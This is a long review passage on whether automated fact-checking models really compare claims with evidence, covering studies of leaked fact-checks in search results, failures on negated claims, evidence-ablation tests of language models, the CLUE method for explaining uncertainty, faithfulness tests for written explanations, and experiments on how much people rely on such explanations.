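DeClarE without its attention layer never reads the claim, yet it does almost as well on Snopes as the full model. Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021), in *Automatic Fake News Detection*, tested whether fact-checking classifiers compare the claim with the evidence. A classifier that does should be more accurate with both texts than with either one alone, because the claim often lacks the information needed to judge it, and judging from the evidence alone is like answering a question without knowing what it is.

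### Three models, three inputs

Hansen and colleagues took 13,581 PolitiFact claims and 5,069 Snopes claims from MultiFC, a public collection of fact-checked claims. The evidence for each claim was the top ten Google search snippets, excluding any from the site that had checked the claim. They kept the sites' own labels, six for PolitiFact (from "true" to "pants on fire!") and five for Snopes, so the task was harder than telling true from false.

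They trained a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees and sees only word counts, an LSTM with attention, and BERT. Each model had one version for the claim, one for the snippets and one for both. These are the macro F1 scores on claims held back for testing:

| Model | PolitiFact: claim | PolitiFact: snippets | PolitiFact: both | Snopes: claim | Snopes: snippets | Snopes: both |
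|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.255 | 0.299 | 0.304 | 0.231 | 0.280 | 0.271 |
| LSTM | 0.237 | 0.295 | 0.294 | 0.243 | 0.253 | 0.253 |
| BERT | 0.282 | 0.359 | 0.292 | 0.312 | 0.321 | 0.313 |

The best PolitiFact model is the BERT version that reads only the snippets. Adding the claim lowers its score from 0.359 to 0.292, which is hardly better than its score with the claim alone. For the other two models, adding the claim makes almost no difference.

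BERT's three Snopes scores are too close to rank. Only 2.8% of the Snopes claims, about 28 in the test set, have the label "mostly true", but that label counts for a fifth of the macro F1. A few lucky guesses on those claims could move the score by 0.01 or more.

Hansen and colleagues also trained on one site and tested on the other. In five of the six comparisons, the version with both inputs had the lowest macro F1.

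The claim does help by one measure, micro F1, which gives every claim equal weight. On Snopes, all three models had their highest micro F1 with both the claim and the snippets. BERT reached 0.556 with both and 0.531 with the snippets alone.

All the scores are low, which limits what the experiment can show. With the Snopes labels grouped into false, mixed and true, BERT with both inputs correctly classified 75%, 26% and 38% of the claims in each group. That is about 63% of all claims, while always answering "false" would get 72%. A more capable model might make better use of the claim. Search snippets are also short and often break off mid-sentence, whereas CredEye and DeClarE take passages from the articles themselves.

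With only two labels, the claim helps slightly. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-distribution Evidence-aware Fake News Detection via Dual Adversarial Debiasing*, repeated the test on the same data with labels of true and false, and included DeClarE among their four models. Its macro F1 on Snopes was 0.616 with the claim, 0.652 with the snippets and 0.664 with both. Every model showed the same pattern on both sites, gaining 0.01 to 0.03 over the better single input. When trained on one site and tested on the other, DeClarE scored between 0.53 and 0.55 with any of the three inputs, little better than chance.

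### Taking the evidence away

Hansen and colleagues then removed the snippets one by one, from the top or the bottom of the search ranking, until none were left. Given both inputs, the random forest and the LSTM quickly got worse, but BERT hardly changed, so it must have relied mainly on the claim's wording. BERT can predict a label from the snippets alone, but it makes little use of them when it also has the claim. If a tool showed the snippets next to this model's verdict, they would look like reasons for the verdict, although they had almost no influence on it.

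Removing the top-ranked snippets lowered every model's performance more than removing the bottom-ranked ones, so the search engine's ranking is related to how useful a snippet is.

Hansen and colleagues conclude that the search results contain information about whether the claim is true. The claim is the search query, and the pages returned for a false claim differ in some way from those returned for a true one. A model that relies on this difference also relies on the search engine, so a change to the engine could make the model perform worse even if the model itself is unchanged.

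### Tone as a possible signal

Kelk, Basseri and colleagues (2022), in another paper called *Automatic Fake News Detection*, asked whether such models are "fact-checking" or "gut-checking". They suspected that BERT was reacting to emotional and sensational writing in the snippets. They filtered the texts, for example by keeping only nouns, verbs and adjectives, and used another model to rewrite them in a more formal or informal style. They also built a version of BERT with an extra input for emotion, based on a dictionary that rates the emotional intensity of about 6,000 terms ("rage" has 0.911 for anger and "interrupt" 0.333).

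For each variant they subtracted the score with snippets only from the score with both inputs. A positive difference means that the claim helped:

| Change | Snopes: macro F1 with both | Snopes: difference | PolitiFact: macro F1 with both | PolitiFact: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.295 | −0.003 | 0.282 | −0.038 |
| Only nouns, verbs and adjectives | 0.340 | +0.046 | 0.285 | −0.022 |
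| Function words removed | 0.304 | +0.043 | 0.303 | −0.023 |
| Emotion intensities added | 0.344 | +0.038 | 0.318 | −0.015 |

These results do not prove that the models rely on tone, though Kelk and colleagues treat them as proof. On PolitiFact the difference stayed negative in every variant. On Snopes, removing function words produced a positive difference mostly because the snippets-only score fell from 0.298 to 0.261. Kelk and colleagues tried more than a dozen variants, and one rare label could produce gains as large as the biggest they found. Adding the emotion input does improve the scores, which suggests that emotional language helps predict the labels, but it can hardly make a model rely less on tone.

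### Fact-checks among the evidence

Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, found a more concrete source of the signal. MultiFC leaves out the page each claim came from, but its evidence can still include other fact-checks of the same claim, or newspapers, blogs and Pinterest posts that repeat the verdict. For the false claim that the country singer Merle Haggard left his estate to an LGBT group, one snippet from Pinterest attributes the story to "fake news reports". Glockner and colleagues call such evidence "leaked" because it exists only after someone has checked the claim.

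They searched the evidence attached to 16,244 false claims for the addresses of fact-checking sites and for telltale phrases, and found apparent leaks for about 70% of the claims. They then checked samples by hand. Of 100 claims with apparent leaks, 97 had at least one real leak, and of 100 without, 32 had leaks that the search had missed. These figures suggest that more than three quarters of the false claims had leaked evidence.

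They also trained BERT on the snippets alone, this time with the page titles, which sometimes begin with a word like "FALSE". On PolitiFact its micro F1 was 59.2% for claims with detected leaks and 23.0% for the rest, where random guessing among six labels would get about 17%. The two groups of claims might differ in other ways, so they also compared the two kinds of snippet on the same 2,103 claims:

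| Input | Accuracy on PolitiFact (%) |
|---|---|
| Leaked snippets only | 57.6 |
| Other snippets only | 25.8 |
| Claim only | 28.8 |

Without the leaks, the snippets were slightly less useful than the claim. The effect was less clear on Snopes, where the leaked snippets mainly pushed the model towards the most common label, "false".

Leaked evidence helps someone who types in an old hoax, since an existing fact-check is the best thing a search could find. It doesn't help with new claims, and one of Glockner's examples is the claim that making COVID-19 vaccines might kill 500,000 sharks. Nobody had published an article saying it wouldn't, because nobody had a reason to. Fact-checkers refuted the claim by tracing it to the false assumption that the vaccines use squalene, a substance harvested from sharks.

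Glockner and colleagues analysed 75 false claims and found that fact-checkers had refuted only 20 with evidence that directly contradicted the claim. For 49, the fact-checkers needed to know what the claim was based on, such as a misread law or a satirical article. Systems that search for the text of the claim cannot establish this. All 75 claims come from two American sites, and other fact-checkers may work differently.

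### What a red "hoax" tells the reader

The phrases that Glockner and colleagues used to find leaks include "rumor", "hoax" and "fake", which are also among CredEye's strongest signs of refutation. When CredEye colours "hoax" red, the colour can be faithful, because the word did lower the score. But a reader will probably also assume that the passage calls this particular claim a hoax and that the software worked this out by comparing the passage with the claim.

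The classifier makes no such comparison. The leak detector flagged a snippet from a news site's page of headlines about the actor Eddie Murphy, one of which mentions a Twitter death hoax. The word "hoax" would push the stance classifier towards "refute" whatever the claim about Murphy was. CredEye's overlap filter removes many irrelevant passages, but it only counts shared words.

CredEye's handling of a claim and its negation shows the problem more clearly. Take "Solar panels drain the sun's energy" and "Solar panels do not drain the sun's energy", and the PolitiFact sentence "It's not true that solar panels drain the sun's energy", with the made-up weights that gave it a support probability of 0.20:

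| Step | "drain" | "do not drain" |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct words and word pairs in the claim | 11 | 15 |
| Of these, found in the sentence | 11 (100%) | 11 (73%) |
| Passes the 40% filter | Yes | Yes |
| Probability that the sentence supports the claim | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The sentence refutes one claim and supports the other, but the stance classifier gives it the same probability both times. The credibility classifier and the weighting of sources don't use the claim either. If the search returns the same articles and the same snippets rank highest, the two claims get the same credibility score. In the three-article example the score was 0.31, so CredEye would label both claims false. The probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 1, so the second score should be 0.69.

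The evidence on the screen would also be nearly identical, with the same words in red. The searches wouldn't return exactly the same pages, but a query containing "do not" might bring up even more rebuttals and lower the true claim's score further.

Popat and colleagues acknowledged part of this in the DeClarE paper, which lists their 2017 model among earlier methods that ignore either the article or the claim. DeClarE takes the claim as input, but in its published formulas the claim can only sharpen or flatten the attention weights, so the model is unlikely to distinguish the two solar claims.

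Hansen and colleagues make a similar argument with the claims "the earth is round" and "the earth is flat". The evidence for both could be the same, and then a model that depends entirely on the evidence can't get both right. But real searches would probably return many debunkings for the flat earth and more ordinary geography for the round earth, so a model could get both right by detecting debunkings. This approach fails for a true claim that denies a well-known hoax, because searching for it also returns debunkings. Fact-checking sites publish few claims of that kind, so tests on their data rarely expose the failure.

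### Test pairs and debiased training

In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a test entirely from such cases for FEVER, a dataset whose claims crowd workers wrote from Wikipedia sentences. BERT got 61.7% of FEVER labels right from the claim alone, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A major reason was that workers who had to write a false claim often just added a negation. In the training data, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" were in claims that the evidence refuted.

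For each selected pair of claim and evidence, Schuster and colleagues wrote a contrary pair. For example, they matched the claim "Tim Roth is an English actor" and a sentence supporting it with the claim "Tim Roth is an American actor" and a sentence altered to support that. Swapping the evidence between the two pairs gives two more, in which the evidence refutes the claim. Every claim and every piece of evidence then appears once with each label, so a model that reads only the claim or only the evidence is right half the time. BERT's accuracy was 86.2% on ordinary FEVER claims and 58.3% on the new pairs.

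They then retrained BERT with more weight on examples that go against the pattern, such as true claims containing "did not". This raised accuracy on the new pairs to 61.6% and lowered it on ordinary FEVER to 84.6%. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) reports a larger gain, 9.8 points, from training a claim-only model alongside the main one, so that the main model learns less from examples whose labels can be predicted from the claim alone.

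Liu and colleagues adapted the idea to claims from Snopes and PolitiFact. They trained one small predictor to guess the label from the claim and another to guess it from the evidence, then trained the main model to make both predictors fail. DeClarE's macro F1 rose from 0.533 to 0.581 when they trained it on Snopes and tested it on PolitiFact, and from 0.549 to 0.579 in the other direction. These gains are only indirect evidence that the model compares the claim with the evidence.

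Giving the model both the claim and the evidence is necessary but may not be enough. In a later chapter of the thesis behind CredEye, Popat presents STANCY, a stance classifier in which BERT reads the claim and the passage together. In principle, this fixes CredEye's problem with negated claims. But the BERT version that Hansen and colleagues tested also read both texts, and it made little use of the claim.

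Searching for evidence both for and against a claim could help with retrieval. *Contradiction to Consensus* (2026) describes a system that has a language model write the negation of each claim, then looks for evidence on both. Its examples show that writing a correct negation can be difficult. For "5% of perinatal mortality is due to low birth weight", the generated negation is that 95% is not due to it, which means the same thing.

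### Do language models use the evidence they get?

Newer systems often have a large language model read the evidence and give the verdict. The model may not need the evidence, because it learned many facts in training. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 without evidence averages 84.0 out of 100 on nine datasets, measured by area under the precision-recall curve. The method with retrieved evidence in the same comparison averages 76.5. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model used its evidence.

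Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, tested whether changing the evidence changed the verdict. They had Llama 3.1 write supporting, refuting or neutral documents about each claim and used these to search for evidence. About half of the evidence found for each of the three perspectives was unique to it, yet the final verdicts remained largely stable. This could mean that the system weighs mixed evidence sensibly, or that its verdicts don't depend much on the evidence.

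A more direct test comes from Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*. They gave models a claim and a set of sentences, and asked for a verdict and the sentences that justified it. They deleted those sentences, asked again, and repeated this four times. A model that depends on its evidence should switch to "not enough information". On FEVER, the models kept this much of their original accuracy:

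| Model | Accuracy with all sentences (%) | Share kept after one deletion (%) | Share kept after four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1 | 56 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2 | 45 | 22 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 83.2 | 33 | 5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 80.8 | 25 | 2 |
| Llama after standard fine-tuning | 96.2 | 89 | 89 |
| Llama after Deng's training | 95.7 | 1 | 0 |

The result after the first deletion overstates the problem, since a Wikipedia article may contain several sentences that settle a claim. That explanation is weaker after four deletions, when Llama still gave the original correct verdict in many cases, sometimes citing sentences that didn't exist. A tool that displayed its cited sentences as the reason for its verdict would often be showing text it didn't need to reach that verdict.

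Standard fine-tuning on claims with their evidence made the model more accurate, but deletions then hardly affected it. Deng and colleagues had left out claims whose correct label was "not enough information", so the fine-tuned model probably learned to always give a verdict. Their own training method uses each claim twice, once with all the sentences and the correct verdict, and once without the relevant sentences and with "not enough information" as the correct answer. This made the model sensitive to deletions even on claims about science, COVID-19 and climate, where it kept less than 10% of its accuracy after one deletion. On the climate claims, its initial accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 84.5% after standard fine-tuning.

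All of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and larger ones may behave differently. The test also only removes evidence, so it can show that a verdict depends on the cited sentence, but not that the verdict would flip if the sentence's meaning were reversed. Schuster's pairs do test this.

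## CLUE: a language model that explains its uncertainty from agreeing and conflicting evidence

CredEye and DeClarE use specially trained classifiers, but many newer systems have a general-purpose language model write the search queries, read the retrieved passages and give the verdict. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) studies one such system. The system's model returns a verdict, a stance and a confidence for each passage, and a justification in ordinary sentences.

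A written justification is easier to follow than words highlighted in red and green, but the same model generates it, and there is no list of weights to check it against.

### How accurately language models check claims

Accuracy depends heavily on the claims and the evidence. *SciTrue* (2026), a system for scientific claims, combines several language models. With GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 among them, it reports a score of 96.2 out of 100 on development data, on a measure that counts claims in pairs. In the official test, the system came first or tied for first in all four categories. It also uses the pairing, which would not be available for a single claim that a user enters.

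Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, gave models a document and asked only whether it supported a claim. Across 12 tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 84.4 out of 100 and GPT-4.1 averaged 83.0.

Accuracy can fall a long way when the system has to find the evidence itself. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that fact-checking organisations have investigated:

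| Input | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Claim only | 81.0 |
| Claim and retrieved passages | 38.1 |
| Claim and evidence chosen by human annotators | 87.3 |

The model did much better without any evidence than with the evidence the search found. AVeriTeC dates from 2023, so the model's training data may have included some of the published fact-checks, and 81% is probably too optimistic for new claims. The sample is small, but the gap between the first two rows is 27 claims out of 63.

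Larger models are not always better at fact-checking. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave models the annotators' evidence for 300 AVeriTeC claims, mixed with irrelevant passages. A 9-billion-parameter model was right on 186 claims, while a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family was right on 156, mainly because it declined to decide far more often. Asking the smaller model five times and taking the majority verdict raised its total to 196.

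An error in the other study by Pavlíček and colleagues shows why written justifications need testing. The claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The system found a sentence that contradicts this, and the model's written reasoning correctly concluded that the claim was refuted, but the verdict field of the same reply contained "supported". A rule that rejects verdicts without a matching passage then changed the result to "not enough information". A reader shown the reasoning next to the final label would get a sound account of the evidence, but it would explain neither the model's verdict nor the system's.

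### From probabilities to a written explanation

*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLUE (Conflict- and Agreement-aware Language-model Uncertainty Explanations), which explains why a model is unsure of its verdict. A confidence score such as "60% confident" doesn't show which pieces of evidence disagree. Phrases such as "I'm not sure" don't either, and they often don't match the model's probabilities.

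This example pairs the claim "Solar panels drain the sun's energy" with two passages. One is satire, "Solar panels drain the sun's energy, experts say", and the other is PolitiFact's rebuttal, "It's not true that solar panels drain the sun's energy". The numbers and word pairs below are invented.

CLUE starts with the model's raw scores for the labels "supports", "refutes" and "neutral". It turns them into probabilities with a softmax, the function that DeClarE uses for its attention weights, and then computes their entropy:

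*u* = −(sum of *P*(label) × ln *P*(label) over all labels)

Suppose that "neutral" has a probability of practically zero, so that only two labels matter:

| Evidence | *P*(refutes) | *P*(supports) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal only | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Rebuttal and satire | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

In the second row, "refutes" contributes −0.60 × ln 0.60 = 0.306 and "supports" contributes −0.40 × ln 0.40 = 0.367, for a total of 0.673. The maximum possible total is 0.69 with two labels and 1.10 with three.

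Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread, and a model can be wrong with an entropy of 0.20. Entropy also does not depend on which labels share the probability. If the model gave 0.60 to "refutes" and 0.40 to "neutral", the entropy would again be 0.67. That split suggests thin evidence, while the one in the table suggests contradictory evidence. A written explanation could distinguish these cases for the reader.

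CLUE next looks for the parts of the input that matter to the verdict. It picks the attention head in the model's final layer that is most important for the answer. The head's weights show how strongly it links each word in one text to each word in another. CLUE collects these weights between the claim and the satire, the claim and the rebuttal, and the satire and the rebuttal.

The Louvain algorithm, which finds communities in networks, then groups words that are strongly linked. Neighbouring words from one text that fall into the same group form a span, and CLUE pairs this span with one from the other text in the same group. The strength of the links between the two spans gives the pair's importance score.

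GPT-4o, a separate model, reads the claim and both passages and labels each pair as "agree", "disagree" or "unrelated". The result for the solar claim might be:

| Texts | Span from the first | Span from the second | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and satire | drain the sun's energy | drain the sun's energy | agree |
| Claim and rebuttal | drain the sun's energy | not true | disagree |
| Satire and rebuttal | experts say | not true | disagree |

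Finally, CLUE puts the three most important pairs and their labels into a prompt, after three worked examples. The prompt instructs the original model to give a verdict and to explain how each agreement or disagreement affects its confidence. Here the model might explain that the satire repeats the claim while the rebuttal denies it, and that this conflict lowers its confidence in the verdict "refutes".

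A second version, CLUE-Span+Steering, also changes the model's attention while it writes. In 100 attention heads, it multiplies the weight on every word outside the chosen spans by 0.01 and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If a head originally puts 20% of its weight on the spans, it ends up putting 0.2/(0.2 + 0.008), or 96%, on them. To choose the 100 heads, Sun and colleagues switched off each head in turn and measured how much the entropy changed.

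CLUE takes about 17 seconds per claim on one graphics processor, compared with 15 for the same model without the pairs. It needs the model's internal scores and attention weights, which companies do not provide for closed models such as GPT-5.5, so it cannot explain the uncertainty of many of the most accurate systems.

### What a pair of passages shows that a coloured word cannot

With the same two passages, CredEye might colour "not true" red and "experts" green. The colours would show that some words count for the claim and others against it, but not whether the passages contradict each other. If the first passage were "Solar panels heat the air around them, experts say", the same words might be coloured, although both passages could now be right. The label "unrelated" would show that the passages don't contradict each other.

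Pairs can also link differently worded expressions. In Sun's "Rodney" example, the claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. A span pair links "the most populous county in the USA" with "Los Angeles County", which shows the reader that the verdict depends on whether these are the same place. CredEye's yellow colouring would not show this link because it marks only words that the claim and the snippet share.

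Real pairs are often less tidy than these. Sun and colleagues inspected 150 pairs from health claims and found that 105 had spans only two tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). In 35 pairs, at least one span was vague or incomplete, such as "is not", or "D" instead of "vitamin D".

Pairs of spans cannot represent missing information either. If the model is unsure because neither passage gives the date the claim depends on, there is no span for CLUE to extract. CLUE covers only agreement and conflict within the input, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty may also come from insufficient evidence, gaps in what the model learned in training, or a conflict between the evidence and what it learned.

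### Testing a written explanation by changing the input

Researchers can test a highlight by deleting the highlighted word from the input, but they can't test a written explanation this way because it isn't part of the input. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) instead adds words to the input. If an added word changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention that word.

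In one example, the model judges how "A tall person in a suit" relates to a description of a man in a black suit who is playing an instrument. Its answer is "neutral", since the man may or may not be tall. When the researchers change "a suit" to "a blue suit", the answer becomes "contradiction". The explanation, "A man is not a tall person", does not mention the colour, so it is unfaithful.

They applied the test to small models on three datasets covering logic and common sense. In the worst set-up for each dataset, they found an unfaithful explanation for 37% to 59% of all inputs. They stress that these figures don't measure overall faithfulness, because the test can only examine cases where an insertion changes the answer. The inserted word might also shift the model's attention to something else in the text, which would be the real reason for the new answer.

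The figures also depend on how many insertions the researchers try for each input, which makes percentages from different papers hard to compare. Suppose that each random insertion has a 5% chance of exposing an unfaithful explanation, independently of the others. Sixteen insertions, the number that Atanasova and colleagues tried, would expose unfaithful explanations for 56% of inputs. Twenty, the number in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), would expose them for 64%.

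An explanation that repeated the whole input would also pass the test every time, because it would always mention the inserted word. Sun and colleagues therefore adapted a later version of the test, which checks whether explanations mention influential insertions more often than unimportant ones. They measure the correlation between how much an inserted word changes the entropy and whether the explanation mentions it. An explanation that mentions everything gets no credit, because it mentions influential and unimportant insertions equally often.

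### What the automatic tests found

Sun and colleagues took 600 claims from HealthVer, which pairs health claims with scientific evidence, and 600 from DRUID, which pairs real-world claims with passages from the web. They inserted 12 random adjectives or adverbs into each input, one at a time. The baseline was the same model with a prompt that asked it to find the three most influential pairs by itself. A correlation of 1 would be perfect, and 0 means no relationship:

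| Model | Dataset | Baseline | CLUE-Span | CLUE-Span+Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | HealthVer | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| OLMo-2-13B | HealthVer | −0.100 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Gemma-2-9B | HealthVer | −0.105 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DRUID | −0.080 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| OLMo-2-13B | DRUID | −0.130 | 0.014 | 0.099 |
| Gemma-2-9B | DRUID | −0.120 | 0.043 | 0.098 |

CLUE beats the baseline in every row, but even its best correlations are weak. If the explanations mentioned half of the inserted words, a correlation of 0.10 would mean that the mentioned words changed the entropy, on average, by only a fifth of a standard deviation more than the others. On HealthVer there is hardly any correlation, and CLUE improves on the baseline mostly because it no longer tends to mention the less influential words.

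Sun and colleagues report that four of the six results with steering are statistically significant at the 1% level. Their calculation treats all 7,200 insertions per dataset as independent, although each group of 12 comes from one claim, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the reported significance suggests. The larger DRUID results would probably remain significant under a stricter test, but the Qwen result on HealthVer might not.

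The measure also misses words that reverse the verdict without changing the entropy. If inserting a word changed the probabilities from 0.9 for "supports" to 0.9 for "refutes", the entropy would stay the same, and the test would count the word as having no influence. This follows from the decision to explain uncertainty rather than the verdict, but a reader would want to know about such a word.

With steering, Qwen's explanations on HealthVer mentioned 44% of the pairs supplied in the prompt, and 53% of the pairs they mentioned were not among those supplied. The explanations still fit the verdicts better than the baseline's. A separate language model judged that 80% of the steered explanations implied the verdict, compared with 74% for the baseline. On DRUID the figures were 77% and 60%.

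The main tests used medium-sized models from 2024. A further test on HealthVer with a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, gave higher correlations of 0.12 for the baseline and 0.18 for CLUE with steering. This suggests that better models may write more faithful explanations even without CLUE, but that CLUE still helps.

### What twelve people preferred

Sun and colleagues also asked 12 people to rank the explanations from the baseline and from the two versions of CLUE. Each person saw 10 claims, each with two pieces of evidence, a verdict and a certainty score. Across the five criteria, people ranked a CLUE explanation first 68% to 76% of the time, and the baseline 25% to 33%.

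Much of this difference may come from how the figures are counted. The two shares add up to about 100%, so the CLUE share seems to combine both versions. Two of the three options were CLUE explanations, so random ranking would put one of them first 67% of the time. The combined share for overall quality was 67.8%. The clearest result was for avoiding redundant information, at 76.2%.

The average ranks are close too. For overall quality, where 1 is best and 3 is worst, the baseline got 1.97, CLUE-Span 1.91 and CLUE-Span+Steering 1.93. The raters also agreed little with each other, as 16 of the 20 reported agreement values are below 0.1 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The study is therefore at most weak evidence that people prefer CLUE's explanations.

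It also measured only preferences, not whether people made better decisions. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested decisions in a larger experiment that gave readers lightly edited CLUE explanations.

### Building highlights into the network

CLUE passes highlights to the model mainly as part of a prompt, which the model may partly ignore. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, build them into the network itself. Their method, G-Tex, works as follows:

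1. Train a model, T5 or BART, to predict labels without explanations.
2. Use its attention weights to extract highlights for each input, in the form of single words, word pairs or span pairs.
3. Turn the highlights into a graph, with a node for every word and edges between highlighted words.
4. Add a layer to the network that combines each word's internal representation with the average of its neighbours' in the graph. Then train the network to produce both the label and an explanation, using explanations written by people as the target.

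Yuan and colleagues used the insertion test. The table shows the percentage of all inputs for which at least one insertion changed the label but the explanation didn't mention it, so lower is better. The e-SNLI task is to decide how two sentences relate, and the ComVE task is to decide which of two statements contradicts common sense.

| Highlights in G-Tex | T5, e-SNLI | T5, ComVE | BART, e-SNLI | BART, ComVE |
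|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 17.7 | 69.0 | 22.5 | 70.5 |
| Single words | 11.1 | 57.5 | 14.8 | 58.3 |
| Word pairs | 11.0 | 76.9 | 15.7 | 68.1 |
| Span pairs | 10.1 | 76.4 | 14.6 | 63.8 |

The largest gain over ordinary training is 12.2 percentage points, for BART with single words on ComVE. Even then, the test found an unfaithful explanation for more than half of the inputs. Pairs made T5 worse on ComVE than having no highlights. Every ComVE input begins with the same question, so links between the question and the statements are less useful, as Yuan and colleagues point out. Fact-checking is more like e-SNLI, because both the claim and the evidence change with each input, but Yuan and colleagues did not test G-Tex on a fact-checking dataset.

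The highlights come from the model in step 1, while the explanation comes from the network after the training in step 4. That training may change how the network arrives at its labels, in which case the highlights would describe a computation it no longer performs. The human-written targets also train the network to give the reasons a person would give for the correct answer, which can differ from the model's own reasons.

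FaithLens, the system Si and colleagues trained, shows the second problem more clearly. During training, an explanation receives a reward if it helps a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, choose the correct label. This should make explanations clear and informative, but an explanation would receive the same reward even if it had nothing to do with how FaithLens reached its answer.

### Whether the text reflects the computation

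An explanation can pass the insertion test without reflecting how the model reached its verdict. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that such tests measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's answers and explanations fit together. They use only the model's inputs and outputs. A model could reach a verdict in one way and then use the input and the verdict to write a sensible reason that happens to mention the inserted word.

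Some researchers have tried to look inside the model, for example by checking whether the same input words influence both the answer and the explanation. According to Sun, it is still unclear whether the existing tests measure faithfulness, self-consistency or something narrower. Sun and colleagues trained three language models to do better on one faithfulness test at a time, using the models' step-by-step reasoning on science and logic questions. The gains often did not carry over to other tests, although they should have if all the tests measured the same property.

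CLUE's explanations may not reflect the model's computation, for three reasons. The model writes its explanation after its verdict, so the explanation cannot have caused the verdict. The entropy comes from a separate run, and the prompt for the explanation contains the claim, the passages and the pairs but not the entropy, so the text can describe the model as quite sure when the entropy is high. The verdict in this later run could also differ from the one that the entropy describes.

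The third place is the labelling. CLUE takes the pairs of passages from the attention weights of the model it explains, but GPT-4o decides whether the passages in each pair agree or conflict. Sun and colleagues argue that the method remains transparent because GPT-4o comes in only after the extraction. Qwen can also replace GPT-4o, which lowers the correlation on DRUID from 0.102 to 0.076. But the explanation tells the reader how the passages relate, and a model other than the one being explained decides that.

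GPT-4o correctly labelled 129 of the 150 sampled pairs (86%). Of the 21 it mislabelled, 13 appeared in the explanations. In those cases, a reader would see a mistaken account of the evidence presented as the reason for the model's uncertainty.

One could test how much the explanation depends on these labels by changing one from "agree" to "disagree", leaving everything else the same, and generating the explanation again. If the new explanation included a conflict as the reason for the uncertainty, that reason would have come from the label, because CLUE computes the entropy before any label exists.

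## What readers do with evidence and explanations

The 12 people who ranked CLUE's explanations never had to act on them. Other researchers have asked people to judge claims, or to accept or reject a system's verdicts, and then checked their decisions. Accepting a wrong verdict is called over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is called under-reliance.

Accuracy alone does not distinguish readers who accept every verdict from readers who catch some of the system's errors. Suppose a system is right about 80 of 100 claims. A reader who accepts every verdict judges 80 claims correctly. A reader who accepts 70 of the 80 right verdicts and 10 of the 20 wrong ones also judges 80 correctly, but catches half of the system's errors.

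### Coloured words and a prediction

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, tested highlights much like CredEye's. Participants had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones written by crowdworkers. A linear classifier that used word counts got 87% of the 320 test reviews right. Some participants saw the ten words with the largest weights in each review highlighted in blue, with darker shades for larger weights. The colour did not show whether a word counted towards "genuine" or "fake", because that would have given away the prediction.

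Each version of the display had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each:

| What people saw besides the review | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1 |
| The prediction | 61.9 |
| The prediction and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7 |
| The prediction and coloured words | 72.5 |
| The prediction and a statement that the classifier is about 87% accurate | 74.6 |

Showing participants coloured words without the prediction helped them only slightly, and even that gain may have come from the practice examples. One participant noticed that a fake review in the practice round was full of "my" and "I", and looked for the same pattern afterwards.

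Adding coloured words to the prediction raised accuracy by more than ten points, but mainly because people followed the classifier more often. They followed 78.7% of its predictions and were right 72.5% of the time. The difference, 6.2% of all reviews, is the share on which they followed a wrong prediction minus the share on which they rejected one. Since 13% of the predictions were wrong, people must have followed a wrong prediction on about 9.6% of reviews and rejected one on about 3.4%. That means they followed about 74% of the wrong predictions and 79% of the right ones, so the colours did very little to help them tell the two apart.

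Highlighting random words also made people follow the classifier more, though less than the real highlights did (73.4% against 78.7%). People followed it more even when they were falsely told that it was 50% accurate, which should have led them to ignore it. The effect of this false statement disappeared when Lai and Tan added that the classifier was "correct 5 out of 10 times".

The participants could not check whether a guest had really stayed at the hotel, and their 51% accuracy without help suggests that they had no useful intuition about fake reviews. According to Chen and colleagues' theoretical result, an explanation cannot show people in this situation when a model is wrong.

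### Convincing explanations of wrong verdicts

In *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking?* (Lim, 2023), 180 participants used automated fact-checkers with explanations. The explanations had limited effects on whether people agreed with the verdict or intended to share the news. But they made people's judgments of the news more uniform, which Lim takes as a sign that people relied on the explanations.

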